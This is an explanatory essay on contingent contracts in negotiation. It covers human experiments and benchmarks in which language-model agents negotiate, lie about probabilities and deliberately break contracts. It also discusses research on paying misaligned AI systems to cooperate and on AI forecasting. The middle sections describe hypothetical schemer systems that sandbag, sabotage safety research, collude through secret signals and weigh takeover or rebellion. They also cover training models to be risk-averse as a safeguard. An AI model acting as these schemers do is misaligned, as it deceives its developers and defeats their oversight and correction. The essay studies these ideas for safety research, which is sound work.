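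The second prediction fitted the results better. When outcomes were uncertain, negotiators made less use of their different priorities and met in the middle more often. This held at several levels of risk. In the third experiment, no trade could reduce the uncertainty, yet people still reached worse agreements than when outcomes were certain, so a wish to avoid risk can't be the whole explanation. Uncertain payoffs may be harder to think about. That would also fit the risk-sharing experiment, in which students divided a gamble badly when they also had to choose it.

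If people react this way to anything uncertain, they may reject a contingent contract that would protect them. For the firm awaiting approval, contract A carried less risk than a cash sale, even though a payment that depends on a later event looks risky.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments randomly allowed some pairs to write a contingent contract, prevented others from doing so, and compared how often the two groups failed to agree. Schauer and colleagues screened 6,608 articles published between 1930 and 2025 and re-examined 581 experiments on negotiations with room for joint gains. They found only four experiments on how uncertain outcomes affect such agreements, and none made this comparison:

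- One had people with unequal power bargain over risky lotteries.
- One compared uncertain gains with uncertain losses.
- One added a single risky issue to several certain ones.
- One made a mediator uncertain, not the negotiators.

They searched for a slightly different kind of study, so they could have missed a relevant one. But the claim that contingent contracts prevent impasse rests mainly on theory and on cases such as Sanofi's purchase of Genzyme, where nobody knows what would have happened without the earnout.

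The experiment wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could give every pair the firm's values and the forecasts of 80% and 30%, and let only half the pairs make the price depend on approval. Careful negotiators in the other half should all walk away, because no fixed price suits both sides. The researchers could count how many of the pairs allowed a contingent price made a deal, and how many of those deals included a large bet, as contract B did.

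### Language models with a bonus already on the table

Researchers have tested AI agents on different parts of the problem. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) includes a negotiation in which one term is a payment that depends on a regulator's approval. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026), agents write their own contracts for a series of deliveries, and a separate test measures whether agents keep such contracts. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), a program enforces the agents' agreements.

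| Study | Models | Do agents have to think of the conditional terms? | What happens if an agent breaks the deal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhu and colleagues | 13 models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 | No | The negotiation ends at signing |
| Sajja and Zimmermann | Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol, all from 2026 | Yes | The other side can stop cooperating |
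| Wyse and colleagues | GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama models and two Qwen 3 models, all from 2025 | No, the rules supply a format | A program carries out the terms |

Developers have released stronger models since each of these studies, so today's agents may do better.

In the licence negotiation, an inventor has discovered a health-related compound, and a firm wants to take it through regulatory approval. They bargain over an upfront payment and a bonus due only on approval, each in the tens of millions of dollars. The inventor privately thinks approval is fairly likely, while the firm thinks it is much less likely. The firm will earn far more if the regulator approves the compound. The inventor may owe a fee on the upfront payment but not on the bonus, like the commission on Jessie's salary.

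Each side's score is its expected gain over walking away, calculated with its own probability. Call the upfront payment *u*, the bonus *b* and the fee rate *f*, and let *p* and *q* be the chances of approval according to the inventor and the firm. The inventor expects to receive (1 − *f*)*u* + *pb*, and the firm expects to pay *u* + *qb*. Their combined score is therefore a fixed amount plus

(*p* − *q*)*b* − *fu*

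The score always rises with the bonus. If the inventor puts approval at 80% and the firm puts it at 30%, each extra $10 million of bonus adds $5 million to the combined score. Apart from the saving on the fee, this is speculative gain. A high score shows that an agent can use a difference in beliefs, but not that it has made anyone richer. The scoring also gives an agent no reason to lower its estimate when the other side is suspiciously keen to bet.

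Zhu and colleagues pool many of their results for this negotiation with those for a seven-issue job offer. Across the two, the models' agreement rates ranged from 80% for ERNIE 4.5 to 98% for GPT-5.2. ERNIE 4.5 took part in deals that left a side worse off than walking away about 7% of the time, while GPT-5 never did.

The models also had to report what the final contract was worth to them. GPT-5.2 was right every time and GPT-5 almost every time, but Grok 3 was right in only 15% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 5%. After adjusting for which models were playing, the researchers found that a correct answer in a given negotiation had no clear effect on how the two sides split the gain.

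Another model, GPT-5, checked the messages for lies, including false statements about a speaker's own probabilities. In the two multi-issue negotiations, it counted about 3 lies per 100 messages from Grok 3 Mini and 48 from Gemini 3 Pro. Each additional lie per message relative to the opponent was associated with a share of the gain about 3 percentage points larger. This is only a correlation, and the count doesn't separate lies about the chance of approval from lies about budgets or rival offers. But the correlation fits the theoretical result that people who trade on their beliefs have a reason to misstate them.

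Business-school students took part in some of the other negotiations. In one job negotiation, pairs of students achieved an average of 87% of the largest possible combined gain, compared with 96% for pairs of GPT-5 agents and 80% for Claude Opus 4.5 pairs. No students negotiated the licence, so there is no evidence on whether people would have made better use of the approval bonus.

### When agents have to think of the clause

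Real negotiators often start from a draft contract that has no line for a contingent payment. Sajja and Zimmermann test this situation in ContractSim, a simulation in which a customer with $200 orders pizza, pasta and soup from a caterer. The two agents exchange messages for up to 50 rounds and can agree on any terms, as long as they state the prices, deliveries and payments. The contract then runs for 11 weeks, alternating between payments and deliveries.

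In the simplest setting, the ingredients for a pizza always cost $4 and always arrive. In the most uncertain settings, they cost anywhere from $4 to $8, as little as half an order may arrive, and up to two units of each ingredient spoil every week. Only the caterer knows these odds. A sensible contract might let the caterer replace a missing pizza with two pastas, make up a shortfall the next week, or accept a smaller payment.

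The agents left such clauses out unless the researchers prompted them to include some. They still reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. When nothing was uncertain, their contracts were fairly efficient. In one of the two highly uncertain settings, only 3 of the 9 model pairings reached contracts that were good for both sides on average, while 7 did in the other. Each pairing negotiated only three times in each setting, so these counts could easily change. Across all six settings, about 15% of contracts left at least one side worse off than no deal.

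A simple program did better than the models. It opened with ambitious terms and lowered its demands as the deadline approached, without revealing its private information. It reached mutually beneficial contracts even in very uncertain settings, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain the models' worse results. Models in both roles often turned down a proposal and later accepted a worse one. Those playing the caterer also had trouble working out what they could deliver, and 11% to 31% of their proposals weren't feasible, compared with less than 4% of the customers' proposals.

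Prompting the agents to consider contingencies led them to add more clauses, but these did little to improve the chance that the caterer could fulfil the contract. This is surprising because the researchers calculated that well-chosen clauses can make both sides better off without making the contract harder to fulfil.

The scoring here avoids the problem with the licence negotiation. The researchers valued each contract using the true odds of price rises, missing deliveries and spoilage, so a bet between two mistaken agents would add nothing to the total. But the test provides little evidence about conflicting forecasts, because the customer lacks the caterer's information rather than holding a rival view of the odds.

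### Keeping the deal

A contingent contract often requires one side to do its part first and rely on the other to pay later. Sajja and Zimmermann wrote 180 contracts and gave them to agents to test whether the agents would keep their promises. The agents' partner was a program, and in one version it kept its promises unless the agent broke the contract first.

The table shows how the models did as caterers with this cooperative customer. The last row is for a program that tries to earn as much as it can while keeping the contract, though bad luck sometimes prevents it from delivering.

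| Caterer | Games in which the caterer broke the contract first | Average profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42% | $54 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 29% | $55 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16% | $41 |
| Program that keeps the contract | 3% | $49 |

Customers broke their contracts even more often. GPT-5.6-Sol did so in 90% of games, usually by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived. This left it about $22 better off on average than a customer program that kept its promises. The last delivery was due in week 10 and the last payment in week 11, so the caterer could not respond. Requiring the payment earlier would protect the caterer but would also let it take the money and deliver nothing.

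Some breaches were accidental. The researchers' preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning classed about 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 56% of the caterers'. In one deliberate breach, Claude Opus 5 made its deliveries until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients, then stopped because it would lose less that way. Agents broke contracts about as often when the terms were 95% likely to be achievable as when they were 55% likely, so difficulty doesn't explain the pattern either.

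How often the agents broke contracts depended heavily on their instructions. The researchers had told them to maximize their own gain, in a game with no court, no reputation to protect and no future business. Omar had the same incentive to default once he had spent Lena's loan. When the researchers told agents not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the share of games with such a breach fell from 16–90% to 2.8–13.1%. These changes also reduced the agents' gains. Customers gained about as much as the program that keeps its promises, and caterers earned much less than the equivalent program.

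An agent that breaks its promises isn't necessarily good at protecting itself. Claude Opus 5 was the caterer most likely to cheat an honest customer, but when the customer program never paid, it kept buying ingredients for a while and lost about $20 on average. GPT-5.6-Sol, as the caterer for the same program, spent nothing on ingredients.

The models behaved similarly when the game was retold as a contract for hotel cleaning or AI computing. The experiment had no human players, so the 90% figure can't show that models are less trustworthy than people would be under the same rules. The figure also comes from contracts that somebody else wrote. An agent might be more or less likely to keep to terms it had negotiated itself, which the experiment didn't test.

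### Letting a program enforce the terms

If agents break promises because nothing stops them, one solution is a contract that executes automatically. Wyse and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with a board game called CT-Bench. Two players cross a four-by-four board of red and blue squares, and moving onto a square uses up one chip of that colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue. Each also has two green chips for the goal square. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and each leftover chip earns 5. A player who doesn't reach the goal gets nothing.

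On half of the 80 boards, the red player can reach the goal alone but the blue player needs help. Suppose Blue needs two red chips. Red can finish with 70 points without helping and would lose 10 points by giving up two chips, so a selfish Red refuses and Blue gets nothing. But Blue can promise Red 20 points, payable only if Blue reaches the goal. Red then ends with 70 − 10 + 20 = 80 points. Blue has saved two of its own chips, so it ends with 60 even after paying. Both gain, even if their forecasts are the same.

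The agents could negotiate one of three types of contract before the game began:

- They could list the squares each would pay for on the other's behalf. A program then moved the chips automatically, and a player who couldn't supply a promised chip scored zero.
- They could make the same kind of agreement in ordinary language, and another AI model would read the conversation and decide whether it covered each move.
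- They could agree to transfer points if a player reached the goal, as Blue did above.

Agents did poorly on the unequal boards without contracts. Wyse and colleagues found that contracts could improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieved. The second type of contract is closest to a business agreement, because someone has to interpret its wording later.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to the missing experiment, because the same models play with and without the option of a contract. But the researchers measured points in a game, not how often two sides with conflicting forecasts walked away. Each model also played only against a copy of itself. Copies may understand each other's proposals more easily than agents from different companies would, and they are less likely to differ much in bargaining skill.

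### What people and models miss

People and models seem to make opposite mistakes. Optimistic people held out for too much and ended up with no deal, while the agents trading with caterers almost always reached one, even when it was worse than having none. A company that sends an agent to negotiate an uncertain contract may therefore need to worry more about bad terms than about an impasse. It could calculate the worst terms it would accept before the talks and check the final contract against them, using a separate program to simulate what happens when prices rise or deliveries fail.

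Both groups also tended towards simple terms. Schauer and colleagues' participants met in the middle when outcomes were uncertain, and the catering agents wrote contracts that ignored the uncertainty. The causes may differ, though. Worrying about a relationship or what a boss will think can keep people from exploring a disagreement. The models left out contingent clauses even though they had no friend or boss to consider.

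These comparisons are rough because people and models did different tasks. The licence negotiation would be a good starting point for a direct test. Researchers could give business students and current models two versions of it, one that lists the approval bonus as a term and one that lists only an upfront price, so that negotiators would have to think of the bonus themselves.

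## Deals between humans and AI systems

The agents in the catering and licence negotiations bargained on behalf of others. Some researchers want developers to be ready to bargain with a *misaligned* AI system, one with goals its developers didn't intend, over what the system itself seems to want. Such a system might sabotage its work or try to take power, and paying it might give it a reason to cooperate.

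People can try making deals with an AI system without first settling whether it can really want things. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that the system only has to act as though it can make a deal.

### What each side would give

Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris describe the central proposal in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025). A *schemer* is a misaligned system that hides its goals and works against its developers when it can get away with it. In their scenario, an AI company in March 2028 relies on a system called CoCo-Q to write its software. CoCo-Q would like to take over but knows it would probably fail, so it mostly does as it is told and sabotages research that might expose it, which nobody notices. In December the company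 deploys a more capable system, CoCo-R, which is also misaligned and eventually takes over.

The company might have prevented this by making a deal with CoCo-Q. An AI can't own property or sue, so the company would give money to a foundation with trustees who represent the system's interests. The system could spend the money on anything harmless, such as a favourite cause or computing time. In return it might:

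- show the company how it is misaligned
- stop *sandbagging*, which means deliberately performing below its ability
- report security holes, and any secret signals that its copies use to collude
- do honest safety research
- refrain from trying to take over.

The company could check a security hole the same day. It might need years to find out whether the research was honest.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic have tried a small deal with Claude 3 Opus. They let the model object to tasks it didn't want to do, and in some versions they offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. According to Transformer, Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the $4,000. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to pass its objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The experiment is therefore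 better evidence that a model will respond to a chance to object than that it will respond to payment.

### Why an early system might accept

CoCo-Q's reservation value is low because it has poor alternatives. It is what Stastny and colleagues call an "early" misaligned system, meaning one with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. A newer system will soon replace it and may want something quite different. CoCo-Q could try to pass on its own goals to that successor, but it would have to work in secret and succeed where its own developers failed, since they couldn't control what CoCo-Q wanted. It could also help its successor and hope for a reward, but the two can't agree on terms beforehand, whereas the company already exists and can make an offer now.

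Some invented numbers illustrate how large the gain could be. Suppose that without a deal, CoCo-Q has a 1% chance of taking control, CoCo-R has a 40% chance, and humans otherwise keep control. With CoCo-Q's help, CoCo-R's chance falls to 20% and humans' chance rises to 80%. If humans promise CoCo-Q 5% of future resources, CoCo-Q's expected share rises from 1% to 4%, and humans' expected share rises from 59% to 76%. Any promise between 1.25% and about 26% would leave both better off. If CoCo-Q thought there was only a 50% chance that humans would keep the promise, it would need at least 2.5%.

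The two sides gain from the deal because they would both lose to CoCo-R, so they don't need different forecasts, risk attitudes or discount rates. If CoCo-Q and CoCo-R had the same goals, most of the gain would disappear, since helping to defeat CoCo-R would work against CoCo-Q's own goals.

### Making AI systems averse to risk

A system with a good chance of taking over is much harder to persuade to cooperate with a payment. Suppose it thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that there is a 51% chance humans would pay it for cooperating. If it is risk-neutral, it will want at least 50/51, or about 98%, of the universe's resources. No company could offer that much, and few people would want a company to do so.

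The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose a remedy in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). Developers would train AI systems to be risk-averse about their own resources, so that a system would, for example, choose a sure $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. They would still try to give it good goals, but if that failed, a modest payment could keep it cooperating. The utility function that Thornley and MacAskill use as their main example is

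*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*)

where *w* is the system's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay. This is the constant absolute risk aversion in Wilson's rule for sharing risk, with a risk tolerance of $100. An even chance of $100 is worth about $38 to such a system, so it takes the $40.

Its utility can never rise above 1, however much it owns. If a rebellion succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise leaves the system with nothing, rebelling is worth at most *p*. If humans pay *x* dollars with probability *a*, cooperating is worth *a*(1 − e^(−0.01*x*)). The system therefore cooperates if

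*x* > 100 × ln(*a* ÷ (*a* − *p*))

If *a* is 51% and *p* is 50%, about $394 is enough, which at a discount rate of 10% is the present value of a wage of about 10 cents a day. Copies of a system might not care about each other's pay, so Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying every copy, which would cost about $100,000 a day for a million copies. They suggest paying each copy tens, hundreds or even thousands of times the minimum, in case developers have misjudged how risk-averse or trusting the system is.

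Other kinds of risk aversion would give less protection. The farmer's square-root utility has no upper limit, so a large enough prize would always justify a rebellion. Many risk-averse people also take bigger gambles as they get richer, but earning wages wouldn't make this system more willing to gamble.

Developers wouldn't have to hit the $100 tolerance exactly. With a tolerance of $1 million, the system would need about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be a bargain for extremely capable labour. Too much risk aversion is also a problem, because a system with a tolerance of only $10 would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than take a 51% chance of being paid $394.

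Small payments could also discourage sandbagging. Suppose some safety research would cut the system's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral system that was 51% sure of being paid would ask for almost 2% of the universe to do the research, while the risk-averse system would ask for about $2.

The same function makes the system extremely averse to losses. In one of Thornley and MacAskill's examples, a system whose only goals are to make blue paperclips and prevent red ones would give up a near-certainty of unlimited blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. A system with the same attitude to human welfare might refuse a very beneficial instruction because of a tiny risk of disaster. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximizing welfare, and think it fits better with a system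 that follows instructions within fixed limits.

### Does low-stakes training work at high stakes?

Developers can afford to train a system on real gambles for $100, but not for enormous sums, so the proposal depends on whether caution learned from small gambles carries over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They trained it only on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then gave it choices labelled "Cooperate" and "Rebel", with prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. To make sense of such sums, they instructed the model in the questions to treat them as quantities of resources far beyond today's economy.

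| Training method | Share of astronomical-stakes choices in which the model cooperated |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2% |
| Imitating example answers | 70% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity, without retraining | 39% |

The conference workshop abstract gives slightly lower figures for the first two training methods, 65% and 46%. The researchers found similar effects in larger and smaller Qwen models and in models from Google and Meta. The training didn't significantly reduce scores on a general knowledge test.

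Raising the cooperation rate from 2% to 70% is a large change, but the model still chose to rebel almost a third of the time. A system that cooperated with 70% probability in each of five unrelated situations would cooperate in all five only 17% of the time. The test also used word problems, so Qwen3-8B had no real chance to take over, and as far as anyone knows, it had no hidden goal that would give it a reason to. A model with such a goal might fake risk aversion in training and drop it when a real opportunity came.

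The model also became more cautious about gambles over lives saved and money for a user. This is encouraging evidence that it learned something general, but Thornley and MacAskill want a system to be cautious only about its own resources. They compare such a system to a hedge fund trader who is careful with personal savings but gets a bonus for taking sensible risks with the fund's money. A system equally cautious with other people's money would be less useful.

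The leading models already show some risk aversion. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how far below its average payoff models valued a gamble. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, the discount rose from about 5% at the lowest stakes to about 15% when the average payoff was $10 million. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it rose from zero to about 8%. A model with a 15% discount would value a gamble with an average payoff of $10 million at $8.5 million, whereas a system with the $100 tolerance would accept $70 in place of a 50% chance of $20 million. Today's models are therefore far from cautious enough for the 10-cent wage to work, if their answers predict their behavior.

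### How beliefs change the price

The system's price depends on its estimates of two probabilities. This table applies the formula above to the system with a $100 tolerance and also gives the share of all resources that a risk-neutral system would want.

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance that humans pay | Least the risk-averse system would accept | Least the risk-neutral system would accept |
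| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 51% | $2 | 2% |
| 10% | 51% | $22 | 20% |
| 50% | 51% | $393 | 98% |
| 50% | 90% | $81 | 56% |
| 80% | 90% | $220 | 89% |
| 95% | 90% | no deal | no deal |

An AI system's risk aversion makes a deal affordable for humans, but only if the system thinks it is more likely to be paid than to rebel successfully. Otherwise, no payment is large enough to persuade it. If the system is already fairly confident that it would win, humans gain more by increasing its trust that they will pay than by offering a larger payment.

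How much humans should offer an AI system depends on how likely they think it is to take over. Suppose a system values resources in proportion to their amount and thinks there is a 50% chance that humans will keep their promise. If it thinks it has a 5% chance of taking over, it would accept a promise of 10% of future resources. If humans put its chance at 20%, they would give up to 20%, so any offer between 10% and 20% would be acceptable to both sides. If the system instead put its own chance at 15%, it would want 30% and they couldn't agree, even though it would still be less confident of a takeover than the humans were.

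Some of the gain in the first case is speculative. If the true chance of a successful rebellion is 20% and humans give the system 15%, the system has accepted too little, and if the true chance is 5%, humans have given too much. But even a failed rebellion could do great damage, and avoiding that damage is a benefit regardless of whose estimate was better.

Each side also gains by misleading the other, the system by exaggerating its chances and the company by exaggerating how closely it is watching. Stastny and colleagues compare this to the political scientist James Fearon's account of why rational states sometimes fight wars that leave both worse off. Fearon's three reasons are private information, an inability to commit to a settlement, and disputes over things that neither side will divide. Stastny and colleagues think the inability to commit is the main obstacle to deals with AI.

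The company has an unusual advantage in these talks because it can remember them and the system, by default, can't. It could learn from one conversation the least a system would accept, then use that against a fresh copy. A system could also reveal that it is misaligned just by starting to bargain. Pan suggests telling aligned systems to bargain as if they were misaligned, so that the company learns nothing until a system accepts.

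### Payment now or payment later

An AI system may expect its developer to retire it within a year, or retrain it until it wants something else. If it cares only about what happens while it is running, money paid in ten years is worthless to it. A system that wants more paperclips to exist has less reason to be impatient, but it may still doubt that anyone will spend the money on paperclips after it is gone.

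A larger payment can compensate an AI system for waiting, but it may not overcome the system's doubt that it will be paid. The system that would accept $394 today would want about $633 in five years if its discount rate were 10%, and about $12,600 if the rate were 100%. Now suppose that it would be 80% sure of getting a payment due tomorrow, but thinks that each year of waiting brings a 10% chance that the promise will lapse. It would then be only 47% sure of getting a payment due in five years, and if it has a 50% chance of a successful rebellion, it will refuse any amount due then.

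Immediate payment works well for things a company can check at once, such as evidence of misalignment. The system doesn't have to rely on a distant promise, but humans could still empty its account, because it has no legal right to the money. Computing time it can use immediately, or a donation that has already gone through, avoids this problem. With any immediate payment, though, the company takes the risk that the system will collect it and carry on sabotaging other work.

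Later payment is better suited to research that nobody can yet judge. Stastny and colleagues would invest most of the foundation's money until society is stable and people have better tools for examining what the system did. The company would have to keep copies of the system and records of its work. Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes a similar deal, in which AI systems promise to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and humans promise to compensate them later if they can verify that the systems complied.

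Holding the money also gives the system a reason to want humans to stay in control, since a successor that took over might not honour the debt. The company shouldn't be the only judge of whether the system kept its side of the deal. The foundation could release part of the payment each time it verified a piece of work, so less of the money would depend on a single ruling far in the future.

### Promises that an AI could believe

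AI companies constantly test their systems in made-up situations, so a system that gets an offer has good reason to think it is another test. Lukas Finnveden proposes three policies in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* (2025):

- Companies would not lie to AI systems about deals, or stage tests that closely resemble a real offer.
- They would choose a particular string of text and always tell the truth when it appears. Software would remove the string from users' messages so that outsiders couldn't use it.
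- If a system helped humans at some cost to itself, they would try to compensate it later so that it didn't regret helping, especially if they had deceived it.

The first policy would rule out some useful experiments on how systems respond to offers. The second would allow them as long as the researchers left out the string. The third doesn't require honesty at the time, but the system has to trust that somebody will eventually work out what it did and what it would have wanted.

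A company that gets better at planting false beliefs in its AI systems also makes its promises to them harder to believe. But a system that humans can fool completely is less likely to be dangerous, so the systems most worth paying may be able to recognize a genuine offer, provided the company has left evidence that would be hard to fake.

Thornley and MacAskill argue that small payments also make it easier for an AI system to trust a company's promise to pay. A company can build a record by paying $400 many times, but nobody can build a record of handing over half the universe. The system would also know that the company had little to gain by cheating it out of $400. It might be less reassured about a payment due after AI had transformed society, when different people might be in charge.

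### Three kinds of barrier

Pan divides the reasons a deal might fail into three groups. There may be too little to gain, the AI may not trust the humans, or the humans may not trust the AI. Pan thinks that none of these problems rules out every deal, and that researchers have focused too much on making human promises believable.

The gains could be small if AI improves very quickly. A company that can fully control its system has no need to offer it a deal, and a few months later the system might be so powerful that it would refuse anything the company could offer. A system might also want something so easy to provide that its developers ought to provide it anyway, which would leave them with less to bargain with.

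Humans may be unable to trust the system even if it means what it says. It might behave as if it had different goals in different conversations, so one copy could agree to a deal that other copies ignore. This matters less when humans want evidence of sabotage, which a single copy can hand over, than when they want a promise not to take over, which every copy has to keep for as long as it runs. The catering agents' broken contracts are another reason to prefer deals that humans can check quickly.

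These barriers make each other worse. In Pan's example, the AI would sell its help for as little as $90 and the humans would pay up to $100, so they could agree if they trusted each other. If each thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other will keep the deal, the AI wants at least $180 and the humans will pay no more than $50, so they can't agree. If the AI had been willing to sell for $10, they could still agree on anything from $20 to $50 despite the same mistrust. The smaller the gains from a deal, the more the two sides need to trust each other to reach it.

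### Would it only delay the rebellion?

A cautious system could accept payment until it was strong enough to be sure that a rebellion would succeed. Thornley and MacAskill accept that payment won't stop a system from rebelling if it is more confident of winning than of being paid. For a system with the $100 risk tolerance, a guaranteed income worth $800 gives a utility of 0.9997, so it would rebel only if it were at least 99.97% sure of success. But if it were only 90% sure of its income, a 90% chance of success would be enough. Thornley and MacAskill expect weaker systems to come first, however, and hope to pay them for evidence and safety research that would help people align the stronger ones.

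It might even be better if an early system took the foolish risk of rebelling, because a failed rebellion could alarm governments more than a paid confession and would leave time to prepare for later systems. But the rebellion might succeed, and if it failed, the company could dismiss it as a malfunction or keep it quiet.

Risk aversion could also stop a system from accepting deals, because admitting to misalignment is a gamble. Suppose that staying hidden gives the system a 90% chance of something worth $100 to it. If its risk tolerance is $100 and it is only 51% sure that humans will pay for a confession, it will stay hidden however much they offer.

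### Would it reward bad behaviour?

Transformer points out that a system could read an offer of $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming as a reason to scheme and keep the evidence. An aligned system might also invent a confession to earn money for a good cause. A reader's comment on *Making deals with early schemers* suggests paying something for an admission and more for compelling evidence. That would make a confession without evidence less profitable, but it would increase the reward for having schemed.

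Paying each system enough to stop it rebelling has a similar flaw, because the most ruthless system would get the most. Another reader's comment on *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying far more to a system that values resources in proportion to their amount, since a small payment wouldn't satisfy it. Every system would then have an incentive to appear to value resources this way. Thornley and MacAskill's basic wage mostly avoids the problem because every system would earn it for following instructions and not doing anything suspicious, so a misaligned system would get no more than an aligned one. Any extra reward for confessing would bring the problem back.

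Confessing could still be a bad deal for the system. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Transformer that a system that confesses risks having its developers modify it or keep it out of use. A fair deal would have to compensate the system for that loss. If developers responded to every confession by training later models until the confessions stopped, they might only be selecting for systems that hide their goals better.

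### Who has the authority to promise?

An AI company doesn't control the far future's resources and can't commit later governments to sharing them. By then, a government could also have taken over the company and its systems, or forbidden it to pay. An outside group has even less power, because it could offer money to an AI company's model but couldn't stop the company from retraining the model the next day.

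This is a serious problem for a deal like the one that promised CoCo-Q 5% of future resources. It matters much less for a deal worth $400, or even $4 million, which a company can pay from its own funds before anything changes. If only small promises are believable, humans can most easily make deals with systems that want little or have become risk-averse.

People other than the developer could also bid for a system that accepts small payments. Thornley and MacAskill reply that a very risk-averse system cares more about whether it will be paid than about how much. If it is 51% sure of getting $394 from its developer and 50% sure of getting the whole universe from a stranger, it will choose the developer. It should also suspect that the stranger's offer is a test. But by the same reasoning, the system would prefer a stranger who paid $400 up front to a company that promised to pay in five years.

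## Whether a better forecaster exploits the other side

An AI system that keeps every promise could still take a person's money if it is better at predicting the event that decides who gets paid. The firm's seller put the chance of approval at 80% and the buyer put it at 30%, and the analysis so far has not depended on who was right. Now suppose the buyer is a company whose AI system forecasts and negotiates for it. If the system knows that 30% is correct and signs anyway, it may be exploiting the seller.

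### How well AI systems forecast

The benchmark ForecastBench compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records of predicting events. Some of its questions concern data series such as share prices. Others, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and more often require judgment about one-off events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that the top system, built by Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would appear by chance about 41% of the time. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

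The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that they also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and revise do better. It adds that some systems may only be copying the market prices they are given. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they saw, and that none demonstrably beat it.

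A forecaster that copies an accurate market price will be accurate too, but it gains no advantage in trading on that market. A buyer who knows the price could still have an advantage over a seller who hasn't looked at it. If there is no market on the firm's approval, the system has to estimate the probability itself.

Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be luck. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. The professionals' lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026, though Metaculus uses a fresh group of people each season. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of the best ten, finishing 12 points behind the professionals.

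Reports of trading profits are weaker evidence. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting one founder whose AI had supposedly turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and another who reported beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, but founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it, and a trader can profit from speed or from other people's careless orders without forecasting especially well. When Grady and colleagues had models bet on a whole football season, every model lost money on average.

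The best systems are therefore about as good as the best people on questions that anyone can research. The firm's seller probably isn't a superforecaster, so the system may well forecast better than she does. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) thinks that AI's main advantage is how much research it can do. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, Preseen, whose agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. But public research can't reveal a trial result that only the seller has seen.

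### Testing the charge on two contracts

For the AI buyer to be exploiting the seller, four things would have to be true:

- The system knows that its forecast is better than hers.
- She would refuse the deal if she knew what it knows.
- Its gain is her loss.
- Taking that gain is unfair.

Contract A, under which the buyer pays $15 million now and $80 million on approval, does not exploit the other side, however well the system forecasts. Each side gains $5 million whatever the regulator decides, so neither gains at the other's expense, and she would still sign if she learned that the true chance of approval was 30%.

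Contract B pays nothing now and $110 million on approval, which adds an even-odds bet of $15 million. The table shows, in millions of dollars, what happens as the bet grows if the true chance of approval is 30%.

| Bet added to contract A | Seller's gain if approved | Seller's gain if rejected | Gain the seller expects at 80% | Seller's true expected gain | Buyer's true expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
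| None (contract A) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 15 | −5 | 11 | 1 | 9 |
| 12.5 | 17.5 | −7.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 10 |
| 15 (contract B) | 20 | −10 | 14 | −1 | 11 |

The seller prefers each row to the one above it, but each is worse for her. The buyer gains $11 million on average under contract B. Only $6 million of that comes at the seller's expense, and the other $5 million is the buyer's half of the value the sale creates.

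She may still do well, since there is a 30% chance that the regulator will approve the product and she will gain $20 million. A company that makes a hundred similar deals on unrelated products doesn't have to rely on luck, because its average gain per deal will usually fall between $8 million and $14 million.

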